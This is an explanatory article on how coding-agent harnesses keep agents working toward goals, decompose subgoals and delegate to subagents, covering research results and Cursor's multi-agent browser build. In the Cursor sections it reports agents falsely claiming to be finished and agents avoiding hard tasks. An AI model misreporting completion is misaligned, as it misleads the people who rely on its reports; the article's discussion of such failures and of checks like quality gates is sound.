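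The judge still receives only what the agent reports. The evaluator in Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* has a similar limitation, since it reads the conversation but runs no commands. Hermes offers a stronger check called a quality gate, a shell command that must succeed before the harness consults the judge. If the command fails, the harness adds the end of its output to the next prompt, and by default it pauses the goal after three retries. For the checkout, the shop's developers could write a script that runs the benchmark and returns an error at 120 ms or above, so that neither model decides whether the checkout is fast enough. The script would still check only what the developers included, so the correctness tests would need their own gate.

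### Persistence without depth

A goal loop runs around the agent's ordinary loop. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) distinguishes the inner loop from the external one that developers build on top of it. The outer loop gives the agent the same goal again, so it puts nothing between the user's goal and the agent's actions, though it can look like a second level.

Codex's database stores at most one goal per thread and has no field for a parent or child goal, so the model can only keep subgoals in its reasoning or its plan. The design is therefore still flat even when a checkout agent has worked for forty turns.

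In Hermes, the `/subgoal` command adds another acceptance criterion to the current goal, so its name is misleading in the terms used here. A user who asked for a bug fix might use it halfway through to request a regression test, and the judge would then require both. The new criterion has no plan, context window or agent of its own. Hermes divides work among agents through a separate task board, and setting a goal never creates a task there. However, a task on the board can run its own goal loop, so a developer can combine persistence with nesting or use either alone.

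### When to use a goal loop

OpenAI recommends an ordinary prompt for small jobs, such as a one-line change, a simple explanation or a short code review, and for questions that need only one answer. It also advises against setting goals with a vague finish line or using a goal to hide uncertainty. If a benchmark gives erratic results, for instance, the goal should state how to handle them. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* adds that a goal should be bigger than one prompt but smaller than an open-ended backlog, and warns against loose lists of unrelated work. Anthropic suggests one kind of backlog as a goal, a set of labelled issues that Claude Code works through until the queue is empty. The issues may have little to do with one another, but the harness can check whether the queue is empty.

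Little evidence exists on how well these loops work. Lulla and colleagues reviewed what practitioners wrote about them in June and July 2026 and found large claims that rested on anecdotes and self-reported figures. They also found reports of heavy token use, including a loop for repairing failed builds that used roughly eight million tokens in 48 hours. They had designed a controlled experiment on loop goals but had not yet run it.

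The best available measurements come from *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 112 long programming tasks, each with many interdependent parts. In one comparison, the harness restarted the agent in a fresh session with its earlier files intact, by default for up to three rounds, which is essentially a short Ralph loop. GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 14.3% of the tasks without restarts and 21.4% with them. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code went from 17.0% to 25.0%. Every model improved except the weakest, which solved no tasks either way. But restarts also give an agent more time and tokens, so some of the gain may come from doing more work.

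Li and colleagues also tested the built-in goal modes on 102 tasks. Codex's solved 20.6%, Claude Code's solved 17.6%, and a separate Ralph implementation solved 7.8%. The models differed between runs, and Li and colleagues warn against treating this as a controlled comparison. The Ralph run appears to have used Opus 4.7, which did better in ordinary Claude Code without restarts, so the low score probably reflects the setup more than the Ralph technique itself. Codex's goal mode appears to have used GPT-5.5, and it scored about the same as GPT-5.5 with plain restarts. If that result holds, the stored record and the audit are more useful for controlling a long run than for solving more tasks.

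Agents in every goal loop also broke things that had worked before. In Codex's goal mode, Li and colleagues found that previously passing tests began to fail an average of 0.34 times per run. The checkout agent should therefore rerun the benchmark and all the correctness tests after its last change, because a pass from an earlier turn may no longer hold.

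## Subtasks inside a single agent

A goal loop can keep the checkout agent working until p95 latency falls below 120 ms, but the model still has to work out what to do next. Harnesses help it divide the goal into subtasks, using anything from a plain to-do list to a tree of subgoals that grows as the agent works. One agent, or one program that controls it, can do this without a separate planner and workers. Experiments suggest that written subtasks help most when the agent can change them after seeing what happens, and a fixed plan can leave an agent worse off than no plan.

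### Task lists

Auto-GPT, one of the first widely used agents of this kind, appeared in March 2023. The user started it by typing a name, a role and up to five goals. On each pass, GPT-4 returned its reasoning, a short plan, a criticism of its own work and one command, such as a web search. The harness ran the command and prompted GPT-4 for the next one. GPT-4 wrote the plan from scratch each time, and the run ended when it issued a command declaring the task complete or when the user stopped the run.

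BabyAGI took one objective and a first task, and kept the list outside the model:

```
repeat:
    take the first task off the list
    the model does it, given the objective and related past results
    save the result
    the model proposes new tasks, given the result and the list
    the model puts the whole list in order of priority
```

Each pass removes one task and may add several, so the list can grow faster than the agent works through it. The original script had no way to check whether it had succeeded and ran until someone stopped it. Auto-GPT users often reported that the agent got stuck in loops, repeating a search or planning without producing anything. Models at the time could read only several thousand tokens at once, so an agent easily lost track of what it had already done.

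Both programs are now obsolete, but agents still use task lists. Szeider (2025), in *CP-Agent*, credits BabyAGI with introducing explicit lists of pending, current and completed tasks. Coding agents now use a simpler version, such as Codex's planning tool, in which the harness neither generates tasks nor runs them. In Szeider's own agent, each entry has an identifier, a description, a status and a priority, and only one entry can be in progress at a time. The run ends when the agent saves its solution, even if some tasks on the list are unfinished.

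Szeider tested this list by removing it. The agent turned puzzles and scheduling problems written in English into formal models that a solver could handle. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 20 easy and 20 hard problems three times with the list and three times without it. On the easy problems, the list raised the number of successful runs from 59 to 60 out of 60, while average token use almost tripled, from 15,000 to 44,000. On the hard problems, successes fell from 52 without the list to 45 with it.

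The drop on hard problems is weak evidence that lists do harm, because three problems account for nine lost runs, while three others improved by four runs in total. One of the three that got worse was a basketball timetable with many interacting rules. The agent solved it every time without the list and never with it. It used 752,000 tokens without the list and only 181,000 with it, so it may have stopped too soon. The experiment also didn't test lists where they seem most useful. Szeider's harness never compacts the history, so the agent could always look back at what it had done, and most runs took under three minutes. A list might be worthwhile in a run of several hours.

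An agent can complete every subgoal and still miss the goal, as with the checkout's three latency targets. *ScopeAct* (2026), a design for agents that operate phone apps, normally checks the whole task after the agent finishes its planned subgoals. In a version without this check, 280 attempts ended as soon as the subgoals were marked complete, and the success rate was 74.4% under the higher of two action limits. A version that kept the check but lacked another component reached 95.1%.

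### When to divide

An agent can also write its whole plan at the start and then carry out the steps. This works badly if one step turns out to be harder than expected, because the plan has no way to break that step down further. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, wait until the agent has failed before planning anything:

```
solve(task, depth):
    the agent tries the task directly
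    if it reports success, return success
    if depth is at the maximum, return failure
    the model writes a few subtasks, joined by AND or OR
    call solve(subtask, depth + 1) on the subtasks in turn
    AND: return success if all of them succeed
    OR:  return success as soon as one succeeds
```

The plans usually have three to five steps, because longer plans would depend on guesses, such as which cupboard holds a mug. OR is for exploration, so "find a mug" might become "look on the countertop" OR "look in the cabinet". The agent itself reports whether it has succeeded, and running out of steps also counts as failure.

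In the checkout example, ADaPT would first let the agent try to reach 120 ms without a plan. If the agent got stuck at 150 ms and reported failure, the model would divide the goal into subtasks. It would divide the database work further only if the agent failed at that too. The harness would need to undo any bad changes from the failed attempts, which matters more for a live shop than for a text game.

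Prasad and colleagues compared ADaPT with four other methods on three benchmarks: ALFWorld, the household game used to test ReAct; WebShop, a simulated online store; and TextCraft, a text game based on Minecraft recipes. One of the other methods was Reflexion, in which the agent notes what went wrong and then retries the whole task. The table shows each method's success rate.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
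|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| ReAct, best of several attempts | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
| Plan first, then execute | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| Reflexion | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

All of these runs used GPT-3.5, so the percentages are out of date. The differences between methods are still informative because the methods used the same agent to carry out actions, except for Reflexion's WebShop figure, which comes from another paper. That paper also reports 38% on WebShop for LATS, a method that searches over several possible courses of action. Planning first gave no advantage on ALFWorld and nearly halved success on WebShop. Extra attempts alone explain little of ADaPT's lead, since repeating the whole task helped only slightly on ALFWorld and not at all on the other two benchmarks. Reflexion did better than repetition but trailed ADaPT by 9 to 20 percentage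 points.

How well ADaPT works depends heavily on the model. If an agent wrongly reports success, the program never divides the task. Prasad and colleagues found, however, that GPT-3.5's reports closely matched the true outcomes. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) later tested ADaPT on TextCraft with other models and reported success rates ranging from 58% with GPT-4o to zero with Claude 3 Haiku.

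In ADaPT, a fixed program decides when to divide. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReAcTree*, give that decision to the model. ReAcTree adds a third set, E, to ReAct's actions (A) and thoughts (L), so that an agent chooses from A ∪ L ∪ E. An element of E has the form (f, [g₁, …, g_K]), where each g is a subgoal in ordinary language and f is one of three rules for running them:

- Sequence runs the subgoals in order and fails as soon as one of them fails.
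- Fallback runs them in order and succeeds as soon as one of them succeeds.
- Parallel runs all of them, in practice one after another, and succeeds if a majority succeed.

Each subgoal gets a new node in the tree with its own context, and that node can act, think or divide its subgoal again at any step. The node stops when it reports success or failure, or when it reaches a limit on the number of decisions. The design resembles a tree of agents because each node has a separate context, but one program runs the same model at every node, one node at a time. Nodes share a record of the locations of objects seen so far, and each node receives examples of similar subgoals from earlier successful runs.

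On 100 household tasks that involve searching several rooms, Qwen 2.5 72B completed 61% with ReAcTree and 31% with ReAct when both had the examples and the shared record. Without either aid, it completed 31% with ReAcTree and 13% with ReAct, so the tree helped even without them. The much smaller 7B model did worse with ReAcTree (2%) than with ReAct (7%) when it had neither aid. Choi and colleagues think the small model couldn't follow the more complicated example in its prompt. With both aids, it completed 37% with ReAcTree and 13% with ReAct.

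Most of the benefit of the three rules came from fallback. The 72B model completed 46% of tasks when it could use only sequences, 61% when it could also use fallbacks, and still 61% with all three. This makes sense for a search task, where an agent often has to try another room. In one example, the ReAct agent never left the kitchen, although the wine it was looking for was in a bedroom.

Dividing the goal badly caused only 4 of the 39 failures that Choi and colleagues examined. Another 13 came from poor searching, 12 from mistakes in carrying out a subgoal and 10 from vague instructions. ReAcTree was also slower than ReAct. On 19 tasks that every setup in a timing test completed, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 199 seconds with ReAcTree and 109 with ReAct, mostly because it made more decisions with ReAcTree.

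The majority rule would be a poor choice for the checkout. If the agent met its targets for database time and outside services but missed the one for the shop's own processing, a parallel node would return success. A sequence would return failure, and a fallback would stop after the first improvement. The right rule depends on how the parts relate to the goal, and the model has to judge this each time it divides a goal.

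Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, choose the depth of a plan before the agent acts. Their planner, AdaPlan-H, takes a task and writes a complete plan in a few broad steps. It can then write the same plan in more detail, and once more in greater detail still, so a plan has one, two or three levels. The agent receives all of the levels together. If u is the task and pᵢ is the plan at level i, the planner computes

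p₁ = f(u)

pᵢ = f(u, p₁, …, pᵢ₋₁)

The planner learns how many levels to write from trial runs:

1. GPT-4o writes five three-level plans for each training task, based on a correct solution.
2. The program cuts each plan off after its first, second and third level, which gives 15 versions.
3. An agent attempts the task several times with each version, and the program averages the rewards.
4. The version with the highest average becomes the training example, with a preference for fewer levels.
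5. Further training teaches the planner to prefer better plans and more suitable depths over worse ones.

On new ALFWorld tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o mini succeeded 40% of the time without a plan and 39% with a plan from GPT-4o, which had no special training as a planner. It succeeded 78% of the time with a trained single-level planner and 83% with AdaPlan-H. Most of the gain came from training the planner, and the extra levels added a little more. GPT-4o's plans lowered Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 75% to 54%.

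The evidence for adjusting the depth is weaker than the evidence for training. Tan and colleagues also trained planners that each used a fixed depth of one, two or three levels. On ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments scored from 0 to 1, the three-level planner scored 0.63 on familiar kinds of task and 0.56 on new ones. With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, AdaPlan-H scored 0.59 and 0.55. On ALFWorld, AdaPlan-H did better than any fixed depth. Adjusting the depth may still save some text on simple tasks, but on these figures it doesn't reliably raise success.

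Keeping the broad plan in view did help. When the agent received only the most detailed level of the plan, it did worse in three of four settings. On new ALFWorld tasks, it succeeded 54% of the time with the last level alone and 59% with all the levels. But AdaPlan-H finishes dividing the task before the first action, so it can't respond as ADaPT does when a particular step fails.

### Subgoals as a way to organise the context

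Subgoals can also determine what the model reads at each step. The record that builds up in an ordinary loop includes details of work the agent finished long ago. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiAgent*, use subgoals to decide what to remove:

1. The model writes a subgoal before it takes any action.
2. It acts until it judges that the subgoal is complete, with all the details in its context.
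3. A model summarises what happened and whether the subgoal succeeded, and the harness replaces the details with this summary.
4. The model writes the next subgoal. If it needs the details of an earlier one, it can call a function to bring them back.

While the agent works on subgoal n, its memory is

m = (g₀, s₀, …, gₙ₋₁, sₙ₋₁, gₙ, aₙ₀, oₙ₁, …)

where g is a subgoal, s a summary, a an action and o an observation. Only the current subgoal still has its actions and observations. This differs from ordinary compaction, which waits until the window is filling up and may cut across unfinished work. After the checkout agent had added a database index, HiAgent would replace dozens of commands and outputs with something like "index added to the orders table; database time now 55 ms". The tree has a depth of one, because subgoals never have subgoals of their own.

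GPT-4-turbo completed 42% of tasks with HiAgent and 21% with the full history, averaged over five kinds of task that include stacking blocks, mixing drinks and changing a tyre. The gain ranged from 50 percentage points on the tyre task to none on a task about moving objects between rooms. HiAgent also used 35% less context and took 19% less time. GPT-4-turbo is an old model, and newer ones handle long histories much better, so they would probably gain less from HiAgent.

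A comparison on the tyre task separates the effect of having subgoals from the effect of clearing the context. Success was 10% with the ordinary loop, 40% when the model wrote subgoals but kept the full history, and 60% with HiAgent. It was 30% when the harness replaced the details of each subgoal with its last observation instead of a proper summary. Discarding details without a good summary may therefore be worse than keeping them. The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests a small set of problems, so the exact differences are weak evidence.

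Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SELFGOAL*, treat subgoals as advice. The program starts with a broad goal, such as making the most money in an auction, and builds a tree of more specific guidelines during play. Each round has three steps:

1. Search: the model reads the current situation and picks the K most useful guidelines from the ends of the branches.
2. Act: the harness adds these guidelines to the prompt, and the model chooses an action.
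3. Decompose: the model derives more concrete guidelines from the ones it picked, given what just happened. The program adds a new guideline only if its similarity to the existing ones is below a threshold ξ.

The tree stops growing after a set number of rounds without a new guideline, but the agent goes on acting until the game ends. No guideline counts as finished, so "Watch for bargains" can be in the prompt early in an auction, drop out for a few rounds and return when money is short.

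Yang and colleagues tested SelfGoal on four games with models from 2023 and early 2024. In the auction, GPT-4's skill rating was 36.5 with ReAct and 39.0 with SelfGoal, but another method that learns from experience also reached 39.0. In a game where players contribute tokens to a shared pot, GPT-4 contributed 19.6% of its tokens with ReAct and 12.0% with SelfGoal. They count the lower contribution as an improvement because each player earns more by contributing nothing. But the group earns less when players contribute less, because the game doubles every token in the pot. The score measures how well an agent pursues its own profit, which may not be what a user wants.

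More detail helped only up to a point. When Yang and colleagues varied ξ from 0.6 to 0.9 in the auction and in a bargaining game, the shallowest tree gave the worst results, but the deepest was not the best. They suggest that the model selected near-duplicate guidelines in place of other useful ones. The quality of the tree also mattered, as GPT-3.5 did better with a tree written by GPT-4 than with its own. SelfGoal used about five times as much computation as the baseline, so a developer would have to compare it with other ways of using that computation.

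Labeling subgoals can also help an agent learn from a person's example. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on 85 web tasks. A person performs the task once while software records a flat log of clicks and typed text. The researchers compared that log with versions that grouped the same actions under named subgoals. For the checkout, twenty clicks might appear under "add a product to the basket", "enter a test address" and "pay with the test card".

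On 43 tasks with vague descriptions, agents passed 76.7% without a demonstration and 90.7% with a demonstration split into labelled groups. The gain of six tasks, with none lost, was statistically significant (p = 0.034). Flat logs gave a smaller gain that was not significant. The significant result doesn't by itself prove that grouping beats a flat log, because it compares labelled groups with no demonstration. On 42 tasks with precise descriptions, no format helped, so the labels seem to supply information that vague requests leave out. Short names were enough, since adding conditions that must hold before and after each group made no measurable difference.

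### Training a model to choose subgoals

All the subgoals so far, apart from AdaPlan-H's plans, came from models that had no special training in choosing them. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, train one model to choose both subgoals and actions by reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they lead to rewards. At each step t, the model reads the current state sₜ and the previous subgoal oₜ₋₁. It then writes three things in order:

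- qₜ, a decision to keep the previous subgoal (0) or switch to a new one (1)
- oₜ, the current subgoal, copied from the previous step or newly written
- aₜ, an action in the environment

If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the model might keep the subgoal "find a cup" for four steps and then switch to "clean the cup". It has no plan for the whole task and works out each subgoal only when it needs one. The run ends when the agent completes the task or reaches the step limit.

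The probability of the three outputs is a product of three factors:

π(qₜ, oₜ, aₜ | sₜ, oₜ₋₁) = π(qₜ | sₜ, oₜ₋₁) × [(1 − qₜ)·1(oₜ = oₜ₋₁) + qₜ·π(oₜ | sₜ)] × π(aₜ | sₜ, oₜ)

The first factor is the probability of keeping or switching the subgoal, the middle factor is the probability of the resulting subgoal, and the last is the probability of the action given that subgoal. The term 1(·) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so if qₜ = 0, the middle factor is 1 for the old subgoal and 0 for any other. If qₜ = 1, it is the probability of writing that particular new subgoal. Multiplying these factors over all steps, together with the probabilities of the environment's responses, gives the probability of a whole run.

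Training is difficult because the reward may arrive only at the end. If the agent fails after 30 steps, it could have chosen a bad subgoal, switched too early or made one wrong move. HiPER therefore estimates two values. H(s) is the expected reward if the model chooses a new subgoal in state s, and L(s, o) is the expected reward if it is pursuing subgoal o in that state. Each level then gets its own credit, based on how much better the result was than expected.

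For an action, the basic quantity is

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ − L(sₜ, o)

where rₜ is any immediate reward and γ is a discount on later rewards. Vₜ is the value of the next state. While the subgoal continues, that value is L(sₜ₊₁, o). On the subgoal's last step it is H(sₜ₊₁), because the model is about to choose again. The action's credit is δₜ plus the later δ values within the same subgoal, with less weight on the more distant ones. An action that brings the cup within reach gets credit even though the agent has not yet finished the task.

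For a subgoal that starts at step b and gives way to another at step e, HiPER treats everything in between as one large step:

δ = R + γᵉ⁻ᵇH(sₑ) − H(s_b)

R is the discounted reward earned during the subgoal. If the expected reward was 0.5 before "find a cup" and 0.7 after it, with no reward in between and no discount, then δ is 0.2. The subgoal's full credit also includes the δ values of later subgoals, again with less weight.

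For the decision to keep or switch, the credit is

(qₜ − β)·[H(sₜ) − L(sₜ, oₜ₋₁)]

where β is the probability that the model gave to switching. Suppose β is 0.2, a new subgoal is worth 0.7 and the old one is worth 0.5. Switching then gets a credit of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and keeping gets −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04. Training makes switching more likely in that situation. If the old subgoal were worth more, the signs would reverse.

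With this training, Qwen2.5-7B completed 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with 90.8% and 75.2% for the best earlier training method. The models are small and the tests fairly old, but the experiments with the 1.5B model show clearly where the gain came from. The table gives that model's success rate on ALFWorld.

| Training | Ordinary ReAct format | Keep-or-switch format |
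|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO, a standard method | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO, which compares groups of runs | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO, the best earlier method | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER's credit on each level | – | 95.3% |

Before training, asking for subgoals made the model worse, possibly because it struggled to follow the format. After training, the format helped with two of the three standard methods. HiPER builds on PPO, so the rise from 81.3% to 95.3% is the best estimate of what the separate credits add. Peng and colleagues also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the credit for actions varies no more than it would with a single-level method. Less variation would help explain why the 7B model passed 80% success after about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO took about 140.

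A trained system may not need especially good initial subgoals. Lu and colleagues trained two small networks for TextCraft, one to propose subgoals and one to carry them out, with about 11 million parameters in total. A language model read 50 example games and wrote a program that split games into stages, which served as the first subgoals. These could look odd. For a birch trapdoor, the program listed one log, six planks and one trapdoor, although the player in the example game had collected two logs and made eight planks. Hand-made subgoals instead matched the player's inventory after each crafting step.

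The system succeeded in 56% of games with the generated subgoals and 58% with the hand-made ones. A network with the same design and training but no subgoals succeeded in 28%. The generated subgoals were therefore almost as useful as the hand-made ones, at least in a simple game where a program can easily check whether the player has six planks.

The ability to revise subgoals mattered much more. Lu and colleagues also gave the second network a fixed sequence of hand-made subgoals from successful games, with no first network to revise them. Success fell to 24%, slightly below the result with no subgoals, because the system could not recover after missing a subgoal. In the full system, the first network learned to propose subgoals that the second could achieve.

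Wrong subgoals lowered the success rate far more than vague ones did. When Lu and colleagues replaced a quarter of the item names in the generated subgoals with other names, success fell from 56% to 9%. An agent looking for the wrong item uses its steps on work that doesn't serve the goal, which it would still be pursuing if it had no subgoals.

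## Subtasks handed to other agents

ReAcTree works through its subgoals one at a time with a single model. Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw let an agent start subagents, which may use different models and can work at the same time. No single context window then has to hold all the work, but each agent has only the information that the others have written down for it.

### What passes between the agents

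An agent starts a subagent by calling a tool, much as it would run a search. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct other agents, lists four things that the orchestrator sets for each subagent: a description of its role, a model, a set of tools, and a local context containing the subtask. People can also define a subagent in advance. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a definition in Claude Code is a text file whose header gives a name, the kind of work the subagent suits, its tools and its model. The rest of the file becomes its system prompt. The online shop's developers might write this one:

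```
---
name: query-profiler
description: Finds slow database queries. Use when a page is slow.
tools: Read, Grep, Bash
model: sonnet
---
You find the causes of slow queries. Report measurements, not guesses.
If the cause lies outside the database, say so.
```

If the main agent wants to know why the checkout spends 90 ms in the database, it can delegate the question as follows:

1. The main agent compares the subtask with the descriptions of the available subagents and picks one.
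2. It writes a task description and passes it to the tool.
3. The harness opens a fresh context window with the subagent's system prompt, the task description, the definitions of its tools and, usually, the project's instruction file.
4. The subagent runs its own loop until it replies with an ordinary message.
5. The harness gives that final message to the main agent as the result of the tool call.
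6. The main agent uses the result, starts another subagent or resumes the same one, which still has its full history.

Neither agent can read the other's window. The table shows what each has in view.

| Text | Main agent | Subagent |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages, including the 120 ms goal | Yes | Only what the task description repeats |
| The main agent's system prompt | Yes | No |
| The project's instruction file | Yes | Usually |
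| The main agent's earlier tool results | Yes | No |
| The subagent's searches and failed attempts | No | Yes |
| The subagent's final message | Yes | Yes |
| Work by other subagents | Only their final messages | No |

The task description is the only channel from the main agent to the subagent, so Anthropic advises developers to include in it any file paths, error messages and decisions that the subagent needs. The table has "usually" because two of Claude Code's built-in subagents, which search code and do research for plans, start without the project's instruction file to save time and money, so they won't receive a rule that is only in that file.

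Information can also get lost when the subagent reports back. If it spends forty steps on a bad idea and leaves this out of its final message, the main agent may start another subagent to try the same thing.

Anthropic's experience with a research product, described below, suggests that a task description needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. For the checkout, it might read:

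```
Whole job: p95 checkout latency below 120 ms, correctness tests passing.
Your part: find which queries account for the 90 ms of database time.
Use: the query log on the staging server.
Limits: change nothing. Another agent is working on the tax lookup.
Return: the three slowest queries, the time each takes, the file that
issues it, and any sign that the cause is not the database.
```

The line about the whole job isn't on Anthropic's list, but it adds little text and lets the subagent judge whether a finding matters. For example, saving 2 ms would be a poor result when the checkout is 60 ms over its target.

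A subagent can also leave its results in files, which helps when they are too long for a message. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes a request for a web page about 24 hours of video-game footage. The main agent started 32 subagents, one for each video, and gave each a file name for its analysis. After reading the files, it started nine more subagents to cut short clips. It gave at least one of these the exact start time and a command to run, so that subagent had almost nothing to decide.

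Only some subtasks are worth delegating. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends delegation when a task involves exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent parts, or when the user wants a review that the earlier conversation hasn't influenced. It recommends keeping the work in one context window if each step needs the full output of the previous one, if two agents would edit the same file, or if the task is small. If the database calls, outside lookups and price calculations in the checkout plan were all in one file, agents working on its three branches would make conflicting edits, even though the branches look independent.

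Anthropic has also loosened and then tightened its limits on delegation in Claude Code. In June 2026 it let subagents start their own subagents, up to five levels deep. In July it turned this off by default, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026). That month it also instructed Claude to start subagents less readily, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026). Anthropic still lets up to 20 subagents run at once in a session by default.

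### A lead researcher and its subagents

Research suits delegation well because several agents can search for different things without interfering with one another. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent reads the user's question, plans an approach and saves the plan outside its context window. Otherwise the plan could be lost, because the harness cuts the lead agent's context off at 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then starts subagents, typically three to five at once, and each one searches the web, evaluates what it finds and returns its findings. The lead agent combines these findings and either starts more subagents or stops. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

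On Anthropic's internal research test, this system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the companies among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Newer models have since replaced both Claude models, so we can't infer from the 90.2% how much subagents would add now.

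The two sides of the comparison also used very different amounts of computation. Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a lead agent with subagents used nearly four times as many tokens as an agent working alone. A test would have to give both sides the same token budget to separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of using more tokens.

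In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. These are correlations, so they don't prove that extra tokens would raise any particular score, but Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on a problem. On that view, a subagent is useful because it provides another context window for those tokens. A better model can help more than extra tokens, though. Moving to Claude Sonnet 4 gave a larger gain than doubling the token budget of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

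Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent delegated poorly, starting 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded by adding rules to the prompt for matching effort to the task. Under these rules, a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison may need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can use more than ten subagents.

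Running subagents and their searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. But the lead agent had to wait for every subagent in a batch to finish, and it couldn't redirect one that had gone off course. Anthropic also warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

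### Building a browser with hundreds of agents

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, ran into both problems when it tried to have agents build a web browser from scratch. It tried flat and nested designs on the same task, which makes the project especially useful for comparing them. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* (2026) gives the fullest account.

Lin started with a single agent, Claude Opus 4.5. It wrote a detailed plan for the browser, and he kept prompting it to "keep going". The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the project, got stuck on details and often announced success when it was far from finished. Lin then had it map out which parts of the project depended on which, and he started separate agents by hand to work on those parts. They got more done, but the results weren't much better, because the agents had no way to communicate or give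 feedback on the project as a whole.

**Equal agents.** Cursor next tried a flat group in which every agent had the same role. The agents used a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim tasks and report progress. A lock allowed only one agent to change the file at a time, but agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as one to three would, and spent most of their time waiting.

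Cursor replaced the lock with a rule that rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting but not the confusion. It also did nothing about a more serious problem, which Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* attributes to the lack of hierarchy. The agents made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks, and none took responsibility for making the whole browser work.

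Cursor separated the roles to give an agent that responsibility. A planner laid out the approach and what the agents had to deliver. An executor was responsible for completing the plan and started workers for the individual tasks. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether to run another round. This design resolved many of the coordination problems and let the workers concentrate on narrow tasks.

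But the design was too rigid. The slowest worker held up the others, and the planner finished the plan before the workers discovered its flaws. Some agents went in unhelpful directions and couldn't change course until the next round.

**One continuous executor.** Cursor then removed the separate planner and let the executor plan as it went. The executor could change its plan at any time and no longer had to wait for all the workers. Cursor also removed the judge, since agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to completion. To limit drift, Cursor added compaction and had agents rewrite their notes instead of adding to them.

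This solved the rigidity but overloaded the executor. It went to sleep at random, stopped starting workers, wrote code itself, failed to merge the workers' changes properly and claimed to be finished before it was. Lin blames the number of jobs it had, which included planning, research, assigning tasks, reviewing code, merging and deciding when to stop. Removing the judge may have made the premature claims worse, because no other agent checked them.

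**Recursive planners and isolated workers.** In the final design, a root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for and writes no code. If a planner finds that its area can be divided, it starts subplanners, each fully responsible for one part, and they can start subplanners of their own. Each worker takes one task and works in its own copy of the code, without contact with other workers or planners. When it finishes, it writes a single handoff, which the harness delivers to the planner that requested the task.

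The handoff covers what the worker did, its findings and concerns, and any departures from the task. The planner receives it as a new message, so even a planner that had finished can look at the latest code and plan more work. Planners no longer wait for a whole round to end, and they have no code to write or merge. Every part of the browser also has a planner responsible for it, which was not the case with the group of equals.

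The history was probably less tidy than this sequence. In the design Lin's earlier post describes, planners could already start subplanners, but a judge still decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

Cursor also used an integrator for a time, an agent that checked quality and combined the workers' changes. Hundreds of workers had to send their code through it, so it became a bottleneck, and changing its prompt didn't help. Cursor removed it after finding that workers could already handle conflicts themselves.

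A similar blockage occurred when Cursor required every commit, or saved set of changes, to be completely correct. One typo could halt the system because many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and recommends a final clean-up before release. The shop would need that clean-up before any new checkout code reached customers.

The final system ran for a week without human intervention, made about 10 million tool calls and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code. In an interview with Willison, Lin said each large machine ran about 300 agents at once. Lin said almost all of the code was runnable, but Cursor never intended the browser for outside use and expected flaws.

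This evidence comes from a company's observations of its own project, not a controlled trial. Cursor changed the models, prompts and instructions along the way, and Lin doesn't report a common test of the browser under each design. Wording alone had large effects. The planner produced only a few tasks when told to generate many, but "Generate 20-100 tasks" led to much more ambitious plans. So the flat group might have done better with other prompts or a better way of claiming tasks. The account is more convincing about how each design failed, because Cursor logged every message and command and saw the major problems recur across many agents.

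### Strong planners and cheaper workers

Later in 2026, Cursor chose a task that was easier to grade. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how agents built a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. They had no access to the source code, the tests or the internet. Cursor then ran a test suite of millions of queries with known answers, which the agents had never been told about. Cursor compared its old harness with a redesigned one, using the same models and time limit.

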